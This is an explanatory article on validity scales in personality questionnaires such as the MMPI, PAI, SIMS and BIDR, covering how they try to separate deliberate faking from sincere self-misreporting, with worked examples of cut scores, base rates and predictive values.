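# Validity scales in personality tests: can they tell faking from not knowing oneself, and what follows for AI self-reports

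## How a self-report can be wrong, and how a test for faking is judged

A self-report inventory is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves by rating or endorsing statements. Clinicians use these inventories to help diagnose mental disorders, employers use them to screen applicants, and researchers use them to measure traits such as conscientiousness. They cost little to give and score. Their weakness is that all the evidence comes from respondents, who may have a reason to distort it or may be wrong about themselves.

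Test makers responded with validity scales, which are extra sets of items that a psychologist scores to judge whether she can interpret the rest of a person's answers. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) and the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), two long questionnaires in common clinical use, both have several built in. A high score on such a scale does not necessarily mean that a person is lying, because many people give false accounts of themselves in good faith when they do not know themselves very well. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether any set of questionnaire items can tell these people from liars. The question now also matters for AI, because researchers give personality questionnaires to language models and have to decide how much to trust the answers.

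### Five people, one answer

A psychologist who scores an inventory assumes that only the person's true level of the trait and random error affect the answers, as Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown explain in *Response biases*. Under this assumption, someone who strongly agrees with "I keep my paperwork in order" counts as more conscientious than someone who merely agrees. The comparison is no longer valid if anything else systematically pushes the answers in one direction.

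Suppose five people tick "agree" beside the statement "I always obey laws".

Some people do always obey laws. They declare their cash income and wait at red lights at three in the morning. Test makers like statements such as "I always obey laws" because these people are rare. *Dishonest responding or true virtue* reports an experiment in which people filled in a scale of impression management (knowingly presenting a favourable picture to an audience) and then did an anonymous task in which they could gain by cheating. Low scorers cheated more than high scorers. So at least some of the people with suspiciously virtuous answers were telling the truth, though they had little at stake when they answered, and job applicants may behave differently.

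The man beside her is lying. He has two speeding convictions, he wants the job, and he guesses that the employer prefers law-abiding staff. Faking means deliberately giving answers that you believe are untrue of yourself. He is "faking good". A claimant who invents symptoms to win a disability pension is "faking bad", and would tick different boxes. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) cites dozens of studies in which people were able to fake, and did so when the stakes were high.

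Another man also has two speeding convictions but believes his answer. He thinks of himself as upright, and speeding does not come to mind when he reads the word "laws". This is self-ignorance, which means sincerely giving a wrong account of oneself, whether through a flattering self-image, a lack of insight or an invented explanation. Wetzel and colleagues use one term, socially desirable responding, for both his answer and the liar's. This is the tendency to give overly positive self-descriptions, whatever the cause. Following the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, they divide it into an intentional part and an unconscious part. Self-ignorance can also make people look worse than they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* describes people with alexithymia, who cannot identify and describe their feelings and can mistake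 common experiences for serious symptoms.

The fourth person has not read the statement. She wants to finish, so she is ticking "agree" all the way down the page, or alternating "agree" and "disagree". Psychologists call this careless responding. The pattern of her answers over a few hundred items may reveal it, but her answer to this one item looks the same as anyone else's.

The last respondent is a confabulator, someone who sincerely produces an invented explanation or memory, with no intent to deceive. The clearest cases come from neurology. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. He says correctly that he is married with four children, but also that he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he answers, wrongly, that they are adopted.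 Henry can't reliably remember, so he fills the gap with something plausible and believes it.

Confabulation does not require brain damage. *What I make up when I wake up* counts sincere false explanations of one's own attitudes and behaviour as confabulation, and treats it as common in normal cognition. So someone with a good memory may still confabulate on a questionnaire. Asked whether she always obeys laws, which she has never considered, she may answer "agree" and explain that her father was a policeman and it rubbed off on her. But *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same process can produce true or false accounts, so falsity cannot be part of the definition. If she happens to be law-abiding, her answer is correct but still poor evidence, because she would have given it even if it were false.

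All five people ticked the same answer, and interviewing them would help less than one might hope. The liar would repeat his lie and the self-flatterer his belief. Confabulators have a strong feeling of being right and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. A confabulated story can also sound normal to a stranger. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

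Police records would be better, and would separate the truthful woman from the two men with convictions. They would not separate the two men from each other, because the men differ only in whether each believed the answer he ticked.

### Cut scores, error rates and base rates

The tester adds up a respondent's answers on a whole validity scale and flags the respondent if the total is beyond a cut score. For example, the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) has 75 true/false items, many of them about unlikely symptoms. It is designed to detect malingering, which means inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for outside gain. Its developers set the cut at more than 14 endorsed symptoms, but many translated versions use more than 16 because the lower cut flagged too many honest people (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the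 Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*).

Researchers judge a cut score by its sensitivity, the share of fakers it flags, and its specificity, the share of honest respondents it does not flag. To estimate either, they must already know who is faking, so they usually tell half the volunteers to fake.

Studies of this kind often report an effect size instead, usually d, which is the difference between the two groups' means measured in standard deviations. If honest volunteers average 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 4, and fakers average 18, then d is 2. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but it is small for sorting individuals. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cut is set to clear 90% of honest respondents, the test flags only about 32% of fakers at a d of 0.8 and about 76% at a d of 2. Flagging 80% takes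 a d of roughly 2.1.

Even good sensitivity and specificity do not answer the question that a clinician or an employer has, which runs the other way: given that this person got a flag, how likely is it that he is faking? That probability is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of fakers among the people who take the test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

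How often a flag is right depends on how common faking is, even if the scale's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a scale has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 100 of the 1,000 people who take it are faking, it flags 80 fakers and 90 honest respondents, so about 47% of flags are right. If 500 of the 1,000 are faking, it flags 400 fakers and 50 honest respondents, and about 89% of flags are right. The absence of a flag becomes less reliable as faking becomes more common. About 98% of the people without a flag are honest in the first case, and about 82% in the second.

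Raising the cut score reduces false alarms but misses more fakers. The Supernormality Scale, a 37-item questionnaire for under-reporting (presenting oneself as healthier than one is), shows how large this trade-off can be. The first two columns below come from *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, which calls the scale's accuracy meagre; the last two are calculated from them using the formula above.

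| Cut score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag is right if 10% fake | Flag is right if 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 14 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 12% | 56% |
| above 17 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 16% | 64% |
| above 21 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 31% | 80% |

At the strictest cut the flags become fairly trustworthy in a population full of fakers, but the scale then misses 72% of them.

Published predictive values need care for the same reason. In an experiment, the researcher decides how many people fake. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* gives predictive values for a memory test at a base rate of 57.7%, because the researchers told 90 of the 156 participants to simulate a brain injury. One cutoff has a sensitivity of 41.1% and a specificity of 75%, and at that base rate a flag is right 69% of the time. In a clinic where one patient in ten simulates, the same cutoff would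 be right about 15% of the time. Rosenfeld, Sands and van Gorp raised this problem in malingering research in *Have We Forgotten the Base Rate Problem?* (2000).

Outside the laboratory, the base rate of faking is usually a guess, but there is a rough figure for hiring. *Do applicants fake?* describes a study in which job applicants later retook the same personality measure with instructions to be honest. Between 30 and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a change the researcher required. If all of them were faking, a flag from the scale in the worked example would be right between 77 and 89% of the time. These figures are probably somewhat high, because a change in score is weaker evidence of intent than a confession.

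### What a high score is evidence of

The arithmetic so far has included only fakers and honest respondents who know themselves. The man with the flattering self-image is neither. Suppose that of 1,000 respondents, 100 are faking, 200 sincerely overrate themselves and 700 are accurate, and that the self-flatterers score as high on the validity scale as the fakers. At the same rates as before, the scale flags 80 fakers, 160 self-flatterers and 70 accurate people. A reader who takes a flag to mean "this account is unreliable" will be right 77% of the time, but one who takes it to mean "this person is faking" will be right 26% of the time.

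Only data can show how high sincere but mistaken people score, and the common validation study provides little evidence on this because its comparison group is healthy volunteers told to answer honestly. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* cites a sensitivity of 95.6% for the SIMS among college students told either to malinger or to answer honestly, and warns that the test's validity in more authentic settings is largely unknown.

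Patients are a harder test of the SIMS. Puente-López and colleagues pooled 34 studies of 8,844 people with a clinical diagnosis who took it in ordinary care, not for a court. An estimated 36% scored above 16. That figure is consistent with both of the ways researchers tend to read such results, as all exaggeration or as all false alarms. A scale with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 36% of patients if 37% of them were feigning, and a scale with a specificity of 0.64 would flag 36% if none of them were.

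Puente-López and colleagues think the truth lies somewhere in between, and their data give some support to both sides. In the studies that had excluded patients with a possible outside incentive, the rate fell to 21%, which suggests that some of the other patients were exaggerating for gain. Yet in one sample of 89 people under treatment for psychotic disorders, with no known reason to feign, 66% scored above the cut on the SIMS, against 18% on a rival inventory at its standard cut. The rival inventory is unlikely to have missed enough liars to explain the difference. The specificity of the SIMS among patients is therefore probably below the 90% that experts recommend. A higher cut might raise it while lowering sensitivity, but very few studies have checked.

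The most instructive sample in the set consists of people with intellectual disability, 77% of whom scored above the cutoff. Some SIMS items contain double negations and conditional clauses, and others resemble questions from an intelligence test. The high scores were probably false positives for feigning, but they correctly indicated that the questionnaire answers were unusable. Whether a score is a false positive therefore depends on what the tester concludes from it.

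Specialists now agree, according to Puente-López and colleagues, that validity tests measure a class of behaviour, such as exaggerating symptoms, and that calling it malingering requires further inferences about intent and motive. *When Patients Overreport Symptoms* (Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons besides malingering why a patient might score high. Earlier tests can make her more likely to say yes, misleading suggestions can escalate her complaints, she may answer inattentively, and some personality traits bias reports upward.

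In *The effects of symptom overreporting on PTSD treatment outcome* (2020), 29 patients in an intensive trauma programme, 14.1% of the total, scored at or above the SIMS cutoff of 24 before treatment. Their PTSD symptoms then fell significantly, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the other patients. Deliberate malingerers would have had little reason to report getting better. However, the group was small, and about a third of them remained above the cutoff at the end.

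Research on validity scales needs to establish whether a high score shows intent to deceive or only that the self-report is inaccurate. Comparing instructed fakers with honest volunteers cannot settle this, however large the effect size (d), because fakers should score high in either case. The research needs to compare people who are faking with people who are sincerely wrong about themselves.

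## How lie scales, infrequency items and consistency checks are built

The first personality questionnaires had no validity scales. During the First World War two American psychologists, Woodworth and Poffenberger, wrote 116 yes-or-no questions to screen army recruits, such as whether it made them uneasy to sit in a small room with the door shut. Pearson's *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a textbook chapter, credits the first validity check to the Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale, a hiring questionnaire from 1935. Its makers counted the "no" answers to its 318 questions and rejected forms with fewer than 132 or more than 214. They also advised against scoring any form with more than 25 blanks.

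Counting the "no" answers exposes people who tick the same column all the way down, but not people who read each question and lie. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley, who built the MMPI from true-or-false statements around 1940, wanted a check on those people too. Hathaway and Paul Meehl wrote in 1946 that earlier test makers had given the problem "a polite nod", as quoted in University of Minnesota Press's training slides *Interpreting the MMPI-2-RF* (2015).

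The MMPI and the PAI use four designs between them, and researchers have recently copied some of these for language models.

| What the scale scores | MMPI | PAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to improbable virtues | Lie (L) | Positive Impression |
| Rare answers | Infrequency (F), Infrequency-Psychopathology (Fp) | Infrequency, Negative Impression |
| Contradictory answers to paired items | VRIN, TRIN | Inconsistency |
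| Answers that distinguish one known group from another | Correction (K) | Rogers and Cashel discriminant functions |

### T scores and norm groups

A raw score of 9 on a validity scale means little until the psychologist knows what other people score. Test publishers therefore give the questionnaire to a norm group, a sample that stands for the general population, and convert raw scores into T scores:

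T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − norm group's mean) ÷ norm group's standard deviation

The average member of the norm group gets a T score of 50, and each standard deviation above the average adds 10. If the norm group averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 2.5, a raw score of 9 becomes a T score of 70. On a bell curve, about 2% of people score that high and about 7% reach 65. Psychologists used 70 as the threshold for an abnormal clinical score on the original MMPI, and use 65 on the MMPI-2, the revision of 1989. (The MMPI-2 adjusts the formula for most clinical scales, so that the same T score is equally rare on each of them.)

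The T score depends on the norm group as much as on the respondent. If another group averaged 6.5 points with the same standard deviation, the same raw score of 9 would be a T score of 60, which is not unusual.

Hathaway and McKinley's norm group was 724 friends and relatives of patients at the University Hospitals in Minneapolis. They were all white and between 16 and 55 years old, and only people then under a doctor's care were excluded. Psychologists compared their clients with these Minnesotans for about half a century. The MMPI-2 replaced them with 2,600 adults chosen to represent the U.S. population. The MMPI-2-RF, a shorter version from 2008, uses 1,138 men and 1,138 women from the same data collection.

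The University of Minnesota Press also supplies averages for narrower comparison groups, including applicants to the clergy, applicants to the police, parents in custody disputes and candidates for weight-loss surgery. A psychologist can use these to see whether an applicant claims unusual virtue compared with other applicants. But if most applicants embellish their answers, an embellished record will look ordinary. Comparing applicants with the general population can instead make honest ones seem to be embellishing, since people who want to be priests may really be more scrupulous than average.

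### Improbable virtues

The 15 items of the MMPI's L scale describe conduct that most people approve of and few manage all the time. Hathaway and McKinley took the idea from Hartshorne and May, who had studied honesty in the 1920s. On one item, a respondent scores a point by denying that he sometimes wants to swear (as paraphrased in Macmillan's *A Sample of MMPI-2 Scales*). One such denial proves little, but a person who claims many rare virtues is unlikely to have them all, so psychologists interpret the total score.

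How rare honest high scorers are depends on whether the virtues go together. Suppose one person in ten could truthfully claim each of the 15 virtues. If the virtues were independent, only about one person in 30,000 could truthfully claim eight or more. But virtues probably cluster. Someone from a strict religious household, for example, may avoid swearing, gossiping and losing her temper for the same reason. Honest high scorers are therefore much more common than that calculation suggests, and their frequency varies from one community to another.

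The best-known scale of this type outside the clinical inventories is the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale. Crowne and Marlowe presented it in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (1960), and built it to fix a fault in an earlier scale by Allen Edwards. Edwards had taken his items from the MMPI, so many of them were about symptoms. A student who denies that his sleep is fitful gets a point for giving the desirable answer, but he may simply sleep well. Crowne and Marlowe wanted items about approved but improbable behaviour unrelated to mental illness.

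Crowne and Marlowe started with 50 items and asked ten judges, all staff or graduate students in psychology, which answer a college student would consider desirable. They kept the 47 items on which at least nine judges agreed. Ten more judges rated how maladjusted a person would seem if he gave the undesirable answers, from 1 (extremely well-adjusted) to 5 (extremely maladjusted). The new items averaged 2.8, close to neutral, and Edwards's averaged 3.9. Crowne and Marlowe then gave the 47 items to 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low scorers. The desirable answers on the final scale include saying that one never starts a long trip without checking that the car is safe, and denying that one sometimes enjoys gossip.

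When 31 students took the final scale twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.89. In a group of 37, the scale correlated at 0.54 with L, partly because five of its items repeat or closely resemble L items.

The weak point of the Marlowe-Crowne scale is its assumption that the items describe improbable behaviour. In a sample of 120 students the average score was 13.7 out of 33, so a typical student claimed about 14 of these supposedly unlikely virtues. Either many of the items describe fairly common behaviour or the typical student was embellishing. Crowne and Marlowe could not tell which, because their judges rated only how desirable each answer was. Nobody measured how common the behaviours were, for example how many students check their cars before a long trip. Crowne and Marlowe took a high score to show a motive, the need for approval, but a careful driver who answers honestly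 also scores a point on the car item.

The Positive Impression scale in Leslie Morey's PAI has nine items in which respondents can deny small faults that most people admit. An invented example is "I sometimes get impatient in a long queue". Respondents rate each item on four points, from "not true at all" to "very true", so the score also reflects how strongly they deny a fault. Like L, the scale assumes that hardly anyone is really free of such faults, but the cheating experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt this.

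Even when the claims are false, the score does not show whether the respondent knows it. The University of Minnesota Press lists both intentional and unintentional under-reporting as possible causes of a high L score, and gives a distorted self-concept as its example of the unintentional kind. On this reading, a driver who lies about his speeding convictions gets the same points as one who has forgotten them.

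### Rare answers

Hathaway and McKinley built the F scale from 64 statements that few people in the norm group had answered in a particular direction. They chose statements on many subjects so that no single experience or interest would produce a high score. A sample item, in Macmillan's paraphrase, is that something is wrong with one's mind, and marking it true adds to the score.

The F scale was originally meant to detect random answering and clerical errors, but military psychologists found that it also rose when people exaggerated their symptoms. This happens because people who invent an illness tend to report strange experiences without knowing how rarely they occur together. According to Pearson's textbook chapter, schizoid people and people who were unduly pessimistic about themselves also got high scores. The pessimists lack self-knowledge but believe the bleak things they report,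 and F does not distinguish them from people who are faking.

The problem is how the items were chosen. On the MMPI-2-RF, an item can enter the revised F scale if no more than 10% of the norm group gives the scored answer. Suppose 1% of the norm group has schizophrenia and all of them give that answer. The item still qualifies as long as no more than another 9% of the group gives it. An answer can therefore be rare in the population but normal for someone with the illness the psychologist is trying to diagnose.

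In 1995 Paul Arbisi and Yossef Ben-Porath published the Infrequency-Psychopathology scale (Fp), which counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. In the MMPI-2-RF version, no more than 20% of psychiatric inpatients, outpatients or people outside clinics give the scored answer to any one of its 21 items, so the average patient scores at most about 4. Someone who invents an illness from a general idea of madness may score much higher, because they don't know which symptoms real patients seldom report. *Normative data for the F(p) scale of the MMPI-2* (Rothke, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) gives response patterns for several clinical samples, so that psychologists can compare a client with patients as well as with the public. The MMPI-2-RF applies the same idea to physical complaints in its Fs scale, which has 16 items about bodily symptoms that at most 25% of medical patients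 report.

Changing the reference group reduces the problem but does not remove it. A patient whose illness is uncommon in the samples can still give answers that are rare among patients. A high Fp score shows that a person's answers are unlike those of the patients in the samples, and the psychologist has to work out why.

Morey split the job between two PAI scales. The Infrequency scale has eight odd items that have little to do with mental illness and that nearly everybody answers the same way, such as (to invent an example) "My favourite sport is underwater chess". A person who marks this "very true" has probably not read it, whether or not she is ill. The Negative Impression scale has nine items describing extreme or bizarre misery, such as (again invented) "I have never enjoyed a single day of my life". This scale is much more like F and has the same problem, because people in severe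 distress also score high on it. But Morey kept each item to a single scale, so an item that counts towards Negative Impression does not also count towards the PAI's depression score, whereas on the original MMPI one answer could raise both F and a clinical scale.

### Contradictory pairs

Meehl and Hathaway considered asking the same question twice and counting contradictions, but decided against it. The printed booklet of the original MMPI nevertheless repeated 16 items word for word, and psychologists used them to spot inconsistent answering. The MMPI-2 dropped the repeats and introduced two consistency scales made of pairs of different items.

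The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) uses 49 pairs of items. In most pairs the two items are similar in meaning, such as "I wake up rested" and "My sleep refreshes me" (an invented example), so a person who marks one true and the other false has contradicted herself. Someone who answers at random will produce many such contradictions. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses 20 pairs of items with opposite meanings, so marking both true or both false is a contradiction. It detects people who agree or disagree with everything. Double trues raise the score and double falses lower it, so a psychologist can tell from the score which way the person was leaning.

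The University of Minnesota Press gives the five criteria that a pair of items had to meet for the MMPI-2-RF versions of these scales. Its worked example for TRIN pairs a statement that the person can count on his family when things go badly with a statement that he hates everyone in his family.

- The answers must be correlated across patients, positively for VRIN and negatively for TRIN. These two correlate at −0.23.
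- The scored combination must be rarer than chance would make it. Patients marked both statements true only 0.27 times as often as they would have if the two answers were unrelated. They marked both false 0.93 times as often, which is close to chance.
- The test's authors must judge the combination to be contradictory. It is hard to rely on people one hates. It is easy not to hate one's family and still not to count on them, so the double false is no contradiction.
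- The combination must reveal little about the subject matter. Marking both true correlates at only −0.10 with a short measure of family problems, against −0.70 for marking both false.
- Neither item may appear in another pair of the same type.

The fourth criterion distinguishes this design from the other three. L, F and K all use the content of the answers, so a real virtue or a real illness can raise them. VRIN and TRIN were designed to depend on content as little as possible, so a high score is good evidence that the person was not responding to what the statements meant. It doesn't show that she was lazy, because she may read poorly, speak English as a second language, be too confused to follow the statements or have put her answers on the wrong lines of the sheet.

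The PAI's Inconsistency scale has ten pairs of items that people normally answer alike. All of these scales miss people who lie consistently. Someone who has decided to appear upright can give upright answers throughout, and someone who sincerely believes he is upright will be just as consistent. Confabulators might contradict themselves if they invented a new answer each time, but those who invent answers from a stable idea of themselves would pass.

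### The K scale and its correction

Meehl developed the K scale for his doctoral dissertation, according to *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005). He and Hathaway wanted to find out how patients who hide their problems differ from other people. They chose 25 men and 25 women in hospital with diagnoses such as alcoholism and psychopathic personality. All 50 had normal clinical scores despite their diagnoses, and a T score of at least 60 on L. Meehl and Hathaway compared these patients with the norm group on every MMPI item and kept the 22 on which response rates differed by at least 30%. Depressed and schizophrenic patients tended to score low on these items, so Meehl and Hathaway added eight more to offset that.

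Hathaway and McKinley had also used this method, empirical keying, to build most of the clinical scales. An item belongs on the hypochondria scale because hypochondriacs answer it differently from other people, whatever it seems to be about. Landis and Katz had shown in 1934 that an item's apparent meaning is a poor guide to how patients will answer it, since schizophrenic patients were less likely than other people to say that they crossed the street to avoid meeting someone. Such an answer can be false and still help with diagnosis. A test built this way can therefore detect illness in a patient who is wrong about himself, if he is wrong in the way that patients with his illness usually are. It fails with a patient who answers like a healthy person, either because he is lying or because he believes he is healthy.

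K was meant to detect that patient. In Macmillan's paraphrase of a sample item, he scores a point by denying that he often feels useless. A guarded but sensible person might well deny this, since it is a subtler claim than never wanting to swear. But Meehl and Hathaway chose their 50 patients by diagnosis and test scores, which do not show what a patient believes about himself. The group probably contained both liars and people with little insight, so the method could not have made K distinguish between them. Paulhus later wrote a questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), to score the two separately.

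Other scales use the same method with different groups. Harrison Gough built his Dissimulation scale from items that people told to simulate mental illness answered differently from people answering normally. The MMPI-2-RF's Response Bias Scale consists of 28 items that correlate with failing performance validity tests, which are ability tests that nearly anyone who tries can pass. The MMPI-2 also has a Fake Bad Scale, which psychologists still dispute. The PAI's Rogers and Cashel functions combine a person's scores on many scales, weighted to best separate people told to fake from people answering honestly.

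Meehl and Hathaway first used K to correct clinical scores. They reasoned that a defensive patient's scores were too low and that K measured roughly how much, so adding some of K back should correct them. They tried different proportions and kept those that best separated patients from the norm group. The standard weights add the whole K score to the scales for psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive worry) and schizophrenia, half to hypochondriasis, 0.4 to psychopathic deviate and 0.2 to hypomania. A person with a raw K score of 20 therefore gets 20 extra points on the schizophrenia scale. The norm group's scores include the same additions, so the correction raises the T scores of people with an above-average K and lowers those of people with a below-average K.

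The K correction works only if K measures only defensiveness. Someone who denies feeling useless may be hiding despair or telling the truth. K's successor on the MMPI-2-RF has 14 items that the University of Minnesota Press describes as signs of good psychological adjustment. If K partly measures good adjustment, the correction raises some people's schizophrenia scores because they are well adjusted.

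Psychologists had doubts about the K correction early on. Pearson's *MMPI-2 and Non-K-Corrected T Scores Bibliography* (2008) lists a 1962 comparison of the MMPI's diagnostic efficiency with and without the correction and a 1967 study of K in predicting success in selling. Pearson, which sells the test, now tells customers that research shows no gain in validity from the correction, and in some cases a loss. It brought uncorrected T scores back into one of its reports so that psychologists could see how much of a clinical score came from the symptoms and how much from K. Pearson advises that when a profile is raised only because of K, the uncorrected scores give the more accurate picture. The Restructured Clinical Scales, introduced in 2003, have no K correction.

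Nevertheless, the correction is still used. Pearson's product page lists the uncorrected profile as an optional extra in the standard score report. Habit may partly explain this, since psychologists spent decades studying what particular patterns of corrected scores mean.

Because empirical keying selects items regardless of content, some clinical scales contain "subtle" items with no visible connection to the illness. Psychologists hoped that fakers would change their answers to the obvious items and overlook the subtle ones, so the difference would reveal the faking. Pearson and the University of Minnesota Press eventually stopped offering the subscales based on this distinction, after finding no good evidence that the subtle items indicated illness more accurately than the obvious ones when people faked.

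### Why validity comes first

Psychologists read the validity scales before any clinical scale. Pearson recommends starting with the scales for inconsistent answering (VRIN and TRIN), then reading those for rare answers (F, Fp and a version of F for the later part of the booklet), and finally those for defensiveness (L, K and a newer scale for superlative self-presentation).

Checking VRIN before F matters because careless answers can look like dishonest ones. The revised F scale has 32 items, and at most 10% of the norm group gives the scored answer to any of them, so the average member scores about 3 or less. A person who flips a coin for every item will score about 16. A psychologist who looked at F first might take him for a malingerer, but she could tell from a very high VRIN score that he had not been reading the items.

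L can mislead in the same way. The scored answer to all 15 of its items is "false", so a bored respondent who marks "false" throughout gets the highest possible L score. A psychologist could detect this from a low TRIN score. Crowne and Marlowe avoided the problem by making "true" the scored answer to 18 of their items and "false" to the other 15. A person who marks everything true scores 18 and one who marks everything false scores 15, neither far from the student average.

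The next step depends on how extreme the scores are. If a record is clearly invalid, Pearson's automated interpretation, the Minnesota Report, prints its graphs with the word "INVALID" on them and offers no interpretation. If the record is doubtful, the report discusses how far the results are usable. The cutoffs vary by setting.

The University of Minnesota Press tells trainees that before calling anyone a malingerer, they should also consider outside incentives, interviews, other tests and information from people who know the client. A malingerer may still be ill. Someone with real depression may exaggerate it to win a claim, and her clinical scores then cannot show how depressed she is.

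## The theory that faking and self-deception can be scored apart

Delroy Paulhus, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, based the BIDR on the idea that a questionnaire can score lying and self-deception separately. The idea came from a puzzle about the older desirability scales.

### Two factors and two questionnaires

Edwards, Crowne and Marlowe, and the British psychologist Hans Eysenck had each written a scale that treated socially desirable responding as a single tendency. If they were right, any two of the scales should have correlated at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the expected correlation would also be 0.8. But studies repeatedly found low correlations between the scales, according to Stöber, Dette and Musch's *Comparing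 Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2002).

Psychologists looked into this with factor analysis, which searches for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among many scales. A scale's loading on a factor shows how strongly the two are related. If two scales load 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and zero on any other, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they load only on separate, unrelated factors, they should not correlate. In the 1960s Jerry Wiggins found that two factors were needed to explain the correlations among the desirability scales. He and other factor analysts named the factors with Greek letters, as Guenole, Brown and Lim note in *Can faking be measured with dedicated validity scales?* Using letters was sensible, because factor analysis shows which scales go together but not why.

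In 1978, Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur distinguished deceiving oneself from deceiving others, which could explain the two factors, and wrote a questionnaire for each. They based the Self-Deception Questionnaire on the psychoanalytic idea that everyone has thoughts they find unacceptable. UBC's *Self-Deceptive Denial (SDD)* explains that some people are especially reluctant to admit ever having common thoughts about sex or about aggression towards their parents. If nearly everyone has such a thought, a person who denies it is probably giving a false answer. Sackeim and Gur counted the denial as self-deception, on the theory that the thought is too threatening to admit even to oneself. But the person may remember the thought and be too embarrassed to report it.

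Stöber and colleagues point out that the questionnaires also had a technical fault. People earned points on the Self-Deception Questionnaire only by denying bad qualities, and on the Other-Deception Questionnaire only by claiming good ones. Someone who hates criticism but never boasts would therefore look like a self-deceiver who is honest with others. This difference between the questionnaires matched a rival theory by the psychologists Millham and Jacobson, who thought the two basic forms of desirable responding were denying faults and claiming virtues, whatever the person believed.

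Paulhus tested the theories against each other in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). Across two studies he gave 511 undergraduates common desirability scales, including the MMPI's L scale and the Marlowe-Crowne scale. The first study produced two main factors. Sackeim and Gur's Self-Deception Questionnaire loaded clearly on one and their Other-Deception Questionnaire on the other, so Paulhus named the factors self-deception and impression management.

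In the second study he used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which measures belong to which factor and then checks how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones. Dividing the measures into self-deception and impression management fitted the data better than dividing them into denial and attribution (claiming virtues).

This is good evidence that Paulhus grouped the scales better than Millham and Jacobson had, but weaker evidence that he named the factors correctly. He called one factor self-deception because Sackeim and Gur's questionnaire loaded on it, and they had assumed, but not observed, that people believed their answers to it. The same correlations would appear if the factors differed in some other way, such as in subject matter.

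Paulhus therefore ran a third study, with 100 students, to look for lying more directly. He compared scores on the desirability scales when students answered anonymously and when they answered publicly. The scales that had loaded highest on the impression management factor rose the most when answers were public. He concluded that researchers should control for impression management when they measure personality, but not for self-deception.

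To control for impression management, a researcher subtracts the part of a trait score that it predicts:

corrected score = trait score − b × (impression management score − average impression management score)

Here b is how many points the trait score rises, on average, for each extra point of impression management. If b is 0.5, an applicant who is 8 points above average on impression management has 4 points subtracted from her conscientiousness score. As with the K correction, she loses these points whether she is lying or really is upright.

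Dodaj (2012) sets out the argument for leaving self-deception uncorrected in *Social Desirability and Self-Reports*. A bias people believe in is part of their personality. Someone who sincerely overrates her own judgement may well act on that belief at work, so correcting her score would throw away information. Ignoring self-deception suits an employer who wants to know whether applicants are honest, but it is bad advice for a clinician, whose patient may sincerely but wrongly believe that he drinks very little. If she controls only for impression management, his answers still mislead her.

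### The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding

Paulhus rewrote some of Sackeim and Gur's items and added new ones to make the BIDR. It has 40 statements, 20 for self-deceptive enhancement (SDE), meaning an inflated self-description that the respondent believes, and 20 for impression management (IM). To fix the earlier problem, he worded half of each scale's items as claims to a good quality and half as admissions of a fault. These four items, two of them paraphrased, come from the sixth version, which Paulhus began distributing in 1988 and researchers still use widely.

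| | Scores for agreeing | Scores for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| SDE | "I always know why I like things" | Bad habits would be difficult to give up |
| IM | Never eavesdropping on a private conversation | "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit" |

Most of the SDE items are exaggerated claims about one's own judgement and self-control. One reads "My first impressions about people are always right". *The Self-Report Method* explains that this item is meant to measure the tendency to claim desirable but very unlikely qualities, not to find good judges of character.

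The IM items concern conduct. Paulhus reasoned that people know whether they speed, so a false denial is probably a lie, whereas they may well be wrong about why they like things. This is plausible for most people. But the item, like those on the L scale, records only what people claim, so a driver who has honestly forgotten speeding also gets the point for impression management. The assumption that the denial is deliberate comes from Paulhus's reasoning.

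Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not true") to 7 ("very true"). The scorer first reverses the items that score for disagreeing, by subtracting the answer from 8, so that a higher number is always the more flattering answer. She can then score the scale in two ways:

- In continuous scoring she adds up all the answers, so each scale runs from 20 to 140.
- In dichotomous scoring she gives one point for each 6 or 7 and nothing for anything lower, so each scale runs from 0 to 20.

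If a man marks 2 for "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit", his answer is reversed to 6, which scores a point in dichotomous scoring. If he marks 3, it is reversed to 5 and scores nothing. In continuous scoring, the two answers differ by only one point out of a possible 140.

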